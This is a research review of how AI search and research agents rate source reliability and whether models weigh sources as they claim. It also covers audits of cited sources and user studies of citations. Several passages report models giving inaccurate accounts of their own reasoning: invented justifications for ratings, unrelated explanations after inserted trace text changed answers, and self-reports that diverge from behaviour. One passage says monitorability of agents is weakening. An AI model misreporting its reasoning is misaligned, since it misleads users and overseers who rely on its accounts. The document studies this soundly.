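NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores each one from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted sum of nine components, such as whether the site often publishes deceptive headlines, according to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025). Another widely used rater, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses a score from 0 to 1 that researchers created for 11,520 sites by merging these ratings with three other lists. On this scale, Reuters scores 1.000 and the New York Times 0.859.

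These methods treat the raters' judgment as the truth. The combined score captures the main pattern that the raters share, not how often an outlet is right. The New York Times's score of 0.859 therefore doesn't mean that 85.9% of its claims are true, and can't be used directly in the calculation above.

Many sources have no rating. The combined score covered 81% of the news citations in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, but only 60% of the references in Google's AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), MBFC's ratings covered 19% of such references. One unrated site in Xu and colleagues' study was nfl.com, which is probably the best source for the American football schedule. Local councils and specialist laboratories are likely to be unrated too, since the raters concentrate on news. An outlet that does have a rating may lose marks for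 challenging a consensus, even when it is right.

Some benchmarks use their own rules instead. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests financial research agents, lists Reuters and companies' investor-relations pages as high-trust and X as low-trust. That is sensible for a company's reported revenue, but its own page is a poor guide to whether its shares are overpriced. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts sources into six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and separately flags state-controlled media. It flags Al Jazeera but not the BBC, on the grounds that the BBC is editorially independent. Its score does not yet account for whether a source is competent in the subject.

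### Inferring reliability from agreement

Truth discovery methods estimate the reliability of sources without a rater. They judge a source by whether its claims are correct, but they have to judge those claims by the reliability of the sources that make them. They usually start with a guess, then alternate between re-estimating the claims and the sources, each from the other.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied this at Google to 2.8 billion facts from the web:

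1. Software extracts simple facts from each page, such as a person's nationality.
2. Every page starts with an assumed accuracy, by default 80%.
3. The method estimates how likely each stated value is to be true, giving more weight to accurate pages.
4. It resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on that page.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The method also estimates whether an error came from the page or from the software that read it. Without this estimate, a page that correctly gives Barack Obama's nationality as American could be rated less reliable because one program misread the nationality as Kenyan. The same distinction applies to a research agent, which could misread a good study and then rate the study as unreliable.

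Google's team estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages this way. But the software could extract only one fact from each of more than a billion pages, too little to judge them individually. The method can pool such a page with others on its site, so a careful specialist page on a poor site may get a low score. The method also assumes that each question has one true answer. That suits a date of birth better than whether a supplement "improves sleep", which may depend on the dose and the patient.

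Truth discovery can sharply lower the estimated accuracy of a source that disagrees with the majority. Suppose three pages give one answer to a yes-or-no question and a fourth gives the other. If every page starts with an estimated accuracy of 80%, the odds are 16:1 against the fourth page's answer, a probability of 6%. If this is the only fact on each page, the fourth page's estimated accuracy then falls to 6% and the others' rises to 94%, which makes the next round even more lopsided. This would happen even if the fourth page were the only one with up-to-date information and the other three had copied an old article.

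*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) looks for sources that copy from others. In its example, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and only one is right about all five. A majority vote among three of the databases gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. The other two databases copy the least accurate of those three, and including them makes the vote wrong for three researchers.

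Shared mistakes are the main clue to copying. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and each question has five possible wrong answers. Independent sources would give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. If one source copied 80% of its entries from the other, this would happen about 16% of the time. A shared mistake is therefore about 20 times as likely under copying, while a shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely.

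This clue doesn't help when the copied material is accurate or when there are too few facts to compare. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that sources can depend on each other in more complicated ways, such as copying from a common original or through a chain of other sources. Knowledge-Based Trust did not try to detect copying, because the problem of doing so for billions of sources was still unsolved. A research agent reads far fewer pages, so it could at least check whether they cite the same trial or press release.

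### Asking a language model

A language model can rate a source in seconds, even one it may know nothing about. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to rate 60 sites as low, medium or high credibility. Half were new, and the rest were established sites represented by recent articles. GPT-5.5 matched the rating from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

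Models also generate false reasons for their ratings. Google's Gemma 3 gave a medium rating to gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates as low, and described it as a Californian food charity with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Eldifrawi and colleagues classed this description as false. Meta's Llama 3.3 rated the site as low, but only because it could find no information about it, a reason that would make every new site unreliable.

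Agreement among several models is much weaker evidence of a source's reliability than agreement among independent raters, because models trained on similar text can share the same errors. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite work by Yang and Menczer in which nine models' ratings of news sites correlated strongly with one another (0.79) but only moderately with human experts' ratings (0.50).

Eldifrawi and colleagues did better with a system that reads a site's articles without knowing the site's name. It checks each article for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and gives recent articles more weight. A simple classifier trained on MBFC's ratings then combines the results. The system's ratings matched MBFC's on 55 of the 60 sites.

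This still treats MBFC as the truth, so it would learn MBFC's mistakes. The system also labels an article misleading if it doesn't align with evidence from a Google search, which could penalize a local paper with an exclusive story or a scientist with a new result. Small samples are another weakness. In one test, the system made no errors on sites with at least eight articles, but a new site may not have that many.

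### Using reliability to choose and weigh passages

A search system can apply reliability scores before the agent writes anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity to the query by a reliability score for its source. Suppose a passage from a specialist blog has a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, while one from a famous newspaper has 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper passage ranks higher, at 0.54 to 0.45, although it is much less relevant. If 0.5 is the default for unknown sources, the blog ranks lower because nobody has rated it, and the reader may never learn that it was considered.

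*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) generates an answer from each source, then takes a vote weighted by each source's reliability. This keeps minority answers under consideration for longer, but the computation grows with the number of sources. The method also requires reliability estimates, and the paper notes that human fact-checking is very labour-intensive.

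Weighted voting can still fail when sources copy each other. In the calculation at the start of this section, a source that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19:1 and outweighs two independent 80% sources, at 16:1. Three independent 80% sources outweigh it, at 64:1. But if three 80% sources all repeat the same article, they should count as one source, at 4:1, and the 95% source should outweigh them.

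*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rough reliability judgment may add little. It uses a language model to label whether each document supports or contradicts each claim in an answer, then measures the share of claims with documents on both sides and how heavily the documents lean against each claim. Both measures treat all documents equally, so a conspiracy site can offset a medical journal.

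Liu and colleagues also showed the conflicts to models and let them answer again. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model first judged how trustworthy each document was, it reached 85.19%. The extra 0.16 points are fewer than two more correct answers per thousand questions, which could easily be chance. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the model had to judge reliability itself, so better estimates might help more.

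Reliability estimates would have to prevent errors like one that Liu and colleagues report. A model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several documents stated that chewing was illegal too. The researchers describe the misleading sources as "seemingly authoritative", so a score based on reputation might have made the error more likely.

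### Audits of the sources that assistants cite

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., October 2025) audited four assistants using 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Some prompts came from a user checking the claim and others from a user who believed it. The researchers rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) data on about 8,000 domains. They also added their own categories, for example counting government sites and research publications as credible.

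| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Credible sources on local claims | Chats citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 69.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 65.6% | 4% |

Low-credibility sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so even a 2% rate put disinformation in roughly one chat in seven. The war in Ukraine was the topic with the most disinformation sources, about three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. All four models are now out of date.

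The audit is less informative about unrated sites. Vykopal and colleagues exclude them from the rates and show their share only in a chart, where Qwen Chat has the largest. An assistant could therefore score well on its rated sources while relying heavily on unrated ones. The scoring formula also lists unrated sites alongside "mixed" ones, so it is unclear whether all unrated sites were excluded. If some were counted, the low scores on local claims could partly reflect missing ratings rather than bad sources.

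In a May 2026 audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos consider 16% a lower bound. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. It could also have wrongly flagged some human writing on the open web, where the researchers had no way to check. They checked 200 of the flagged pages for disclosures of AI use and found none.

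An AI-generated page is not necessarily unreliable. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, and their authors may have used AI to improve their English. The greater concern for an audit may be that ten pages written by similar models could repeat the same error while looking like ten independent sources.

The audit also shows the limits of rating whole sites. The four assistants cited 59% of the domains only once, so rating every domain in advance would be a lot of work for little benefit. Two-thirds of the domains with flagged pages had just one, so a single label for the site would misdescribe either that page or the rest of the site.

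### Disagreement, politics and individual claims

Expert raters agree with each other fairly well. Eldifrawi and colleagues note that the correlation between MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings is 0.81, so one set accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. That is good enough to compare large groups of outlets, but the two raters could still disagree seriously about any one of them.

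The choice of ratings can change the result of an audit. Using the combined score, Xu and colleagues found that sources in Google's AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. The AI Overviews' sources also scored higher on two other sets of ratings, but a third, based on links between sites, showed no significant difference. The result also depended on which search results they counted, since the top-ranked result was on average slightly more credible than the AI Overview's sources.

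Political bias is harder to measure. According to Yang and Menczer, language models tend to rate left-leaning sites as more credible. But if expert raters also score one side's outlets higher, that could reflect real differences in accuracy, the raters' own politics, or both, and the ratings alone can't show which. A fairer test would have people check individual claims without knowing which outlet published them.

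A reliable outlet can publish an unreliable claim. Suppose a newspaper is right in 95% of its 900 political claims and 60% of its 100 medical ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but someone checking a medical claim should use 60%. An outlet with a low rating can also publish a reliable article. MBFC rates Fox News as low credibility, but the only Fox article in Eldifrawi and colleagues' data was neutral and factual, so their system rated the site highly. They count this as an error, which it is if the goal is to rate Fox News, but the system's rating was probably more useful than MBFC's to a reader deciding whether to trust that article.

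A report can be wrong even when its sources are reliable. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an AI Overview's sources was largely unrelated to whether those sources supported its claims. A reliability score therefore can't replace checking that each cited source supports the claim attached to it.

### What a reliability judgment should disclose

For readers to be able to contest it, a reliability judgment needs to state its basis, date, scope and uncertainty. For one of the studies in the sleep example, it could look like this:

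| | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Basis | Randomized trial of 240 adults, read in full; no outlet rating used; another cited paper reports the same trial |
| Date | Published in 2024; assessed in November 2026, with no retraction found |
| Scope | Time taken to fall asleep over four weeks, not long-term safety |
| Uncertainty | Moderate, because no independent team has repeated the trial |

If the basis is an outlet rating, the agent should name the rater and give the score, so that a reader who distrusts a rater such as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) can discount its score. When two papers report on the same trial, listing the shared data under the basis prevents the trial from being counted twice. The date matters because outlets improve or decline and journals retract papers. The scope should show whether the judgment applies to a site, a page or a single claim.

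Uncertainty about reliability grows when an agent combines sources. If a source's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, its support moves a claim from even odds to a probability between 60% and 90%. If two independent sources like this support the claim, the range is 69% to 99%, so a single figure would convey far too much confidence. The agent also needs to separate "unrated" from "low", or it will keep marking down new and local sources because nobody has assessed them.

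## Do models weigh sources the way they say they do?

Models only sometimes weigh sources the way they say they do. Several models can identify the more reliable of two sources almost perfectly, yet give the same answer regardless of which source is more reliable. Models' stated reasons match their choices better than chance, but the evidence for this comes mostly from simple, artificial decisions.

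### Swapping the track records

A model can judge a source's reliability correctly without that judgment affecting its report. As with citations, the way to test for an effect is to change something about the source and see whether the answer changes.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran a test of this kind on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, the other in 4 of 8. The test has three steps:

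1. Ask the model which source has the better record.
2. In a separate conversation, ask which location the evidence supports better.
3. Swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged and ask about the location again.

If one source supports answer A and the other supports answer B, then:

Effect of the swap = how often the model picks B when B's source has the better record − how often it picks B when A's source does

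An effect of 0 points means the records made no difference, and 100 means the model always sided with the better record. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
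| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 42.3 | −0.2 |

GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in all 300 pairs, while Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer in none. Failing to notice the better record can't explain the low scores, because the effect of the swap was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the pairs in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times.

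The fourth column compares two speakers who pass on the same piece of evidence with two who each have their own. GPT-5.4 was very sensitive to this difference, although it nearly ignored track records. The last column shows the effect of moving a report to a different place in the text. A negative number means the model favoured whatever came later. The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B far more than track records did.

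These effects also depend on the situation. In another part of the test, independent evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by only 0.7 points instead of 42.3. A single figure shown to users for how much a model values independence would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

The disputed scenarios have no single right answer, so a small effect is not necessarily a mistake. A record of eight reports is also short. If two equally reliable sources had 11 correct reports between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 about 28% of the time. The scenarios also include an earlier trusted record, which a model might reasonably prefer to either report. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, most of the models in the table were right nearly every time. Ignoring track records may be defensible, but a product would mislead users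 if it displayed those records as the basis for an answer when the model had ignored them.

The comparison between models is less certain. The researchers ran the open models without a reasoning step and the commercial ones with their providers' settings, so some of the differences could come from how much each model reasoned before answering.

### Telling a model how to weigh sources

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models pay more attention to track records. They restated the key facts in prose, listed them in a ledger, or combined the ledger with a general rule. The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support. The table shows the effect of swapping records, in percentage points.

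| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

A ledger resembles the structured list of sources a research agent might show its users. Presenting the facts in a ledger had little more effect for track records than stating them in prose, while the rule had a large effect on both 27B models.

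The rule's effects varied between models. The 9B model still ignored track records but became more sensitive to whether reports shared the same evidence; that effect rose from 36 to 58 points. Qwen3.5-27B became less sensitive to when events had happened. A developer who adds such a rule would have to test it on each model, and these results cover only one family of models.

### Familiar names and repeated text

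An agent searching the open web usually has a source's name but rarely a clear record of its past accuracy. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models run real searches for products, hotels and research papers. They inferred which sites each model preferred from its choices between equally suitable results.

They then compared pairs in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the less suitable result came from a site the model preferred and the more suitable one from a site it tended to avoid, the model picked the less suitable result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and subjects, and count only cases where the model picked exactly one of the two results.

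A preferred site may be better in ways that the listed requirements miss, but its name also had an effect. Giving the same item a preferred site's name raised its chance of selection in every model and subject. Song and colleagues reduced the preference by supplying missing information about the items, which suggests that models use the name as a substitute for that information. An agent that chooses pages from short extracts may therefore rely on names more than one that reads full pages.

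Models do not always describe their source preferences correctly. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to rank sources directly, then gave them matching texts with different source names and recorded their choices. Agreement between the stated rankings and the choices varied widely. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but in practice it gave more weight to those with more.

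Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. But in a test with real news stories, swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which stories the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. This instruction was much vaguer than the weighting rule in Zhang and colleagues' test, which may explain why it had less effect.

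In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources because real outlets differ in many ways. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or organization and measured how much adding the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

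Repetition could reverse this ranking. In each case below, a government agency supported one answer and social media supported the other.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the information | 34 |
| One account, with the same information shown twice | 30 |
| Two accounts named above a single copy | 6 |

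The repeated text mattered far more than the number of accounts behind it. In the sleep example, several copies of a press release could outweigh a trial that the agent rates more highly. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. Giving one small model extra training and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Larger models may respond to repetition differently. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, repeating a report made Claude Opus 4.7 about 17 points more likely to accept it and GPT-6 Sol 23 points less likely.

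Schuster and colleagues also asked each model which of two sources was more credible, without giving it any facts to judge. They made 15 comparisons with each of the 13 models, and in 38 of the 195, the stated preference contradicted the model's behaviour. Two models, for example, favoured claims from younger people but rated older people as more credible.

In another 139 comparisons, the stated preference matched the direction of the behaviour but was stronger. This may be the bigger problem for a displayed score, because a wide gap between two sources' ratings could correspond to a small difference in their influence. The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first, so a research agent might do better.

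### What the reasoning trace reveals

A reasoning trace can show the agent comparing its sources, but it may not show how the agent actually weighed them. The text of a trace does affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting sentences into the traces of three open models and checking whether the answers changed.

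One question asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and all three models almost always included Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted one of two reasons to leave him out. The plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. The table shows averages over 50 such questions.

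| Model | Included the expected item after a plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without the inserted text, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. When they left it out, they often gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. An agent's later account of why it dropped a study could be wrong in the same way, even if its trace contained the real reason.

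The disclosure rates may be underestimates. The paper reports 30,000 follow-up questions for 30,000 altered runs, so it may include runs in which the model listed Einstein anyway and had no omission to explain. Leaving those runs out could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons to about 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7%. Models may also report their own reasoning more reliably than they report inserted sentences.

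Even a reader with the full trace can't easily tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's solutions to maths problems. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached its original answer:

Importance of a step = chance of reaching that answer after the step − chance before it

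In one trace, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. One check made no difference, but the other found a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best untrained judge reached about one-ninth of the highest score the noisy measurements allowed. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on wrong solutions, but only 10–20% on correct ones. The solutions came from small Qwen models, and a step that rejects a source might be easier to recognize than a step in a geometry proof. Still, a sentence such as "this study is too small to trust" may look decisive in a trace but have no effect on the conclusion.

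Suggesting an answer in the question can make the reasoning even less informative. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, 58% of one small model's traces contained at least one step that affected the answer. When the question included a suggested answer, only 15% did. If a user asks the sleep agent to confirm that the supplement works, the agent might therefore discuss the evidence at length without that discussion affecting its answer.

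The problem may be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour from an agent's actions and reasoning are weakening.

### Where stated weights match behaviour

Some studies find a partial match between the weights models report and the weights they use. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different factors when making decisions, then asked the models how much weight they gave each factor. Because the researchers had instilled the weights, they could check the answers. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for 25% to 30% of the variation in the actual weights. Further training on examples of accurate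 reports improved the match.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences they had not trained into the models. Four models, each with and without extra reasoning, chose between pairs of options described by four attributes, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these choices and used it to predict new ones, with 80% accuracy, and to estimate which attribute had mattered most in each choice.

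The attribute the model named as most important matched this estimate 61% of the time. A random guess among all four attributes would match 25% of the time, and a guess among only those that favoured the chosen option would match at least a third of the time. GPT-5-mini did best, matching on 85% of policy choices when it reasoned first. GPT-5-nano matched on only 37% of software choices without extra reasoning. The estimates also contain errors, which may explain some of the mismatches.

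Freedman and Toni also asked the models to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was, which is close to what a reliability display would show. The highest-scored attribute again matched the estimate 61% of the time, so asking for numbers made the reports look more precise but no more accurate overall.

More general questions produce worse self-reports. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own tendencies, such as flattering users, correlated only 0.04 on average with their measured behaviour. Forecasts by an outside analyst reached 0.30. When the models and the analyst both received the models' past results, the analyst still did better, by 0.28 to 0.19. Someone who wants to know how an agent treats small trials would probably learn more from reading its past reports than from asking it.

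### What a displayed reliability score can tell a user

A displayed score shows how the agent rated a source when asked. It can be useful even if it didn't influence the report. A reader who sees that the sleep report relies on a study the agent rated low has a good reason to be careful.

The score does not show the user how much the source affected the conclusion. It also can't rule out that the agent relied on a familiar journal name, repeated text or the order of its search results instead.

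A user can at least check whether the scores fit the conclusion. Suppose the agent gives a study favouring the supplement a 90% chance of being right and an independent, unfavourable study a 60% chance. If the claim started at even odds, the two studies together give an 86% probability that the supplement works. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 14%. A report that concludes the supplement doesn't work needs to explain why it departs from the original scores.

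A conclusion that fits the scores is weaker evidence that the agent used them, because it may have chosen scores to suit a conclusion it had already reached. The developer could make this harder by having a separate model score each study from its methods, without seeing the results, though this would not guarantee that the agent used the scores.

Only rerunning an agent with changed source scores could show whether the scores affected its conclusions. The company that offers the agent could publish the result beside the scores, for example that swapping two studies' scores reversed the conclusion in 33 of 100 test questions. The test questions should resemble those that users ask, since Zhang and colleagues found that the same model can respond strongly to independent evidence in one setting and barely at all in another.

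## What do people do when an answer shows its sources?

People tend to trust an answer slightly more when it shows its sources, but they rarely open them. In the main experiment that compared people's decisions with the right answers, showing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they still accepted most of them.

Trusting an answer, opening its sources and judging it correctly are separate outcomes, and many studies measure only one or two of them. A reader of the sleep report might rate it as more trustworthy because it has four links, without opening any. Another might open a study, misread it and accept a false claim. A rise in trust or clicks therefore does not show whether people make more or fewer mistakes.

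### Trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US participants Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Of these participants, 785 saw the answers with clickable references, 814 saw the same text without them, and the rest saw other variations. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and references raised the average rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

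That effect is small and less certain than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups, about 3% of the reshuffles produced a difference at least as large.

The study also tested bad links. For seven of the nine questions, a second version of the answer had one link that was broken (five questions) or led to an irrelevant page (two questions). Each participant saw some answers with a bad link and some without. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for irrelevant pages alone is too imprecise to be useful because it comes from only two questions.

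Google's original answer about inflation was wrong. It recommended policies for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References still raised trust in this answer, one of only three for which they had a clear effect. Participants could have spotted the mistake from the article's title alone, so few can have looked at it closely.

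Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that bad citations lowered trust. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer's text or random ones taken from other participants' questions. Even the "valid" citations were therefore chosen after the answer was written, and nobody checked that they supported it.

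Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a long list of sources may increase trust little more than a single link does.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw sources | 785 | 197 |
| Questions | Nine set questions | Participants' own |
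| Bad sources | One swapped link in an answer | Every citation in an answer |
| Easiest way to notice | Usually opening the link | Moving the mouse over the citation number |
| Effect of showing sources | +0.09 on a 7-point scale, good and bad links combined | +0.39 on a 10-point scale, valid citations only |
| Effect of bad sources compared with good ones | −0.02, possibly chance | −0.27 |

The studies' designs explain at least part of the conflict. Ding and colleagues made bad citations much easier to spot than Li and Aral did. Someone who asked about taxes and saw a recipe site's address would know at once that something was wrong. A broken link looks normal until someone clicks it, and in Li and Aral's test the other links in the answer still worked.

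However, participants looked at a citation's address for only about one answer in ten. For those checks to cause the whole 0.27-point drop, the checked answers would need to score about 2.7 points lower. When participants checked an answer's random citations, its score averaged 7.55, less than a point below the typical answer with citations. Some of the drop may be a chance difference between the groups, especially since this analysis also treats ratings from the same person as independent.

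It is also unclear whether random citations are better than none. Their advantage is about 0.1 points (0.39 minus 0.27), which is small enough to be chance. The safest reading of the two experiments is that sources raise trust a little and people penalize bad sources only when they notice them.

### Opening a source

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Many knew they should check its answers, but seeing citations was usually enough to reassure them, particularly if the answer seemed plausible. One said they "would not go the extra step" of looking at the cited website if the answer already gave them what they needed.

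Another student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and opened a citation from a health service organization, which they assumed would be reliable. It led to a training course with "thyme" in its name, about talking to people in distress. The student began to wonder whether the answer was true but still thought its claims were probably correct because they sounded logical.

The share of people who check sources varies widely with the setting and with what researchers count as a check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports very different rates from two studies, one in which 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher and another in which 308 people answered questions online.

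| Study | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 63.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with sources |

People probably check sources more when a researcher is watching, so the online rates are likely closer to normal behaviour. Averages also hide large differences between people. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time they could.

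In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. People may check the answers they already doubt, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Participants who found a random citation did not trust later answers noticeably less.

### How the display changes attention

People may move the mouse over sources more when they are more visible, but may not open more of them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay about it. The topics were universal health care, the regulation of social media, and gene editing in human embryos, eggs or sperm. One group saw no sources. The other four saw the same title, website name and short extract for each source, but in different places.

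| Display | Where the source details appear | Average hovers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Hidden until the user opens the list | 3.8 |
| Hover card | Hidden until the mouse is over a citation | 5.2 |
| Footer | Always visible below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | Always visible beside the relevant text | 24.0 |

A hover means the mouse moved over a citation or a source card. Cards that are always visible take up more of the screen, so the mouse may cross them by accident while people scroll. He and Liu do not report a minimum time for a hover, and some of the roughly fivefold difference may not reflect reading.

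People in every group averaged less than one click each, although everyone had to send at least four messages to the chatbot. Those given the collapsible list clicked most, averaging 0.85 clicks, and those given the hover card clicked least, averaging 0.32. He and Liu suggest that people who could preview a source saw less need to open it. They may have learned something useful from the preview, so counting clicks can miss some checking. But a short extract may leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer.

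The displays had little effect on how credible people found the chatbot. With about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found.

The sidebar increased agreement with the claims in the topics, compared with showing no sources. He and Liu suggest a sidebar may make the chatbot more persuasive. The topics have no agreed right answers, so the result can't show whether participants' judgement improved or worsened.

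The evidence for this effect is also fairly weak. Only this one of the eight estimates for agreement reached statistical significance. It applies to a chat with no citations, and in the fitted model the effect shrinks as citations are added, reaching zero at about 30. That trend could also be due to chance, but it makes the size of the effect in a normal chat hard to judge.

### Clicks on Google

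People click on sources much less often in everyday searches than in experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

The true rate could be somewhat higher because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the search pages again in April, when Google may already have changed some of the summaries and their sources. Some phones show no sources until the user taps a button, which probably makes clicks less likely.

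People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for query length, query form and differences between users. However, Google did not show the summaries at random, so they may not have caused the whole difference.

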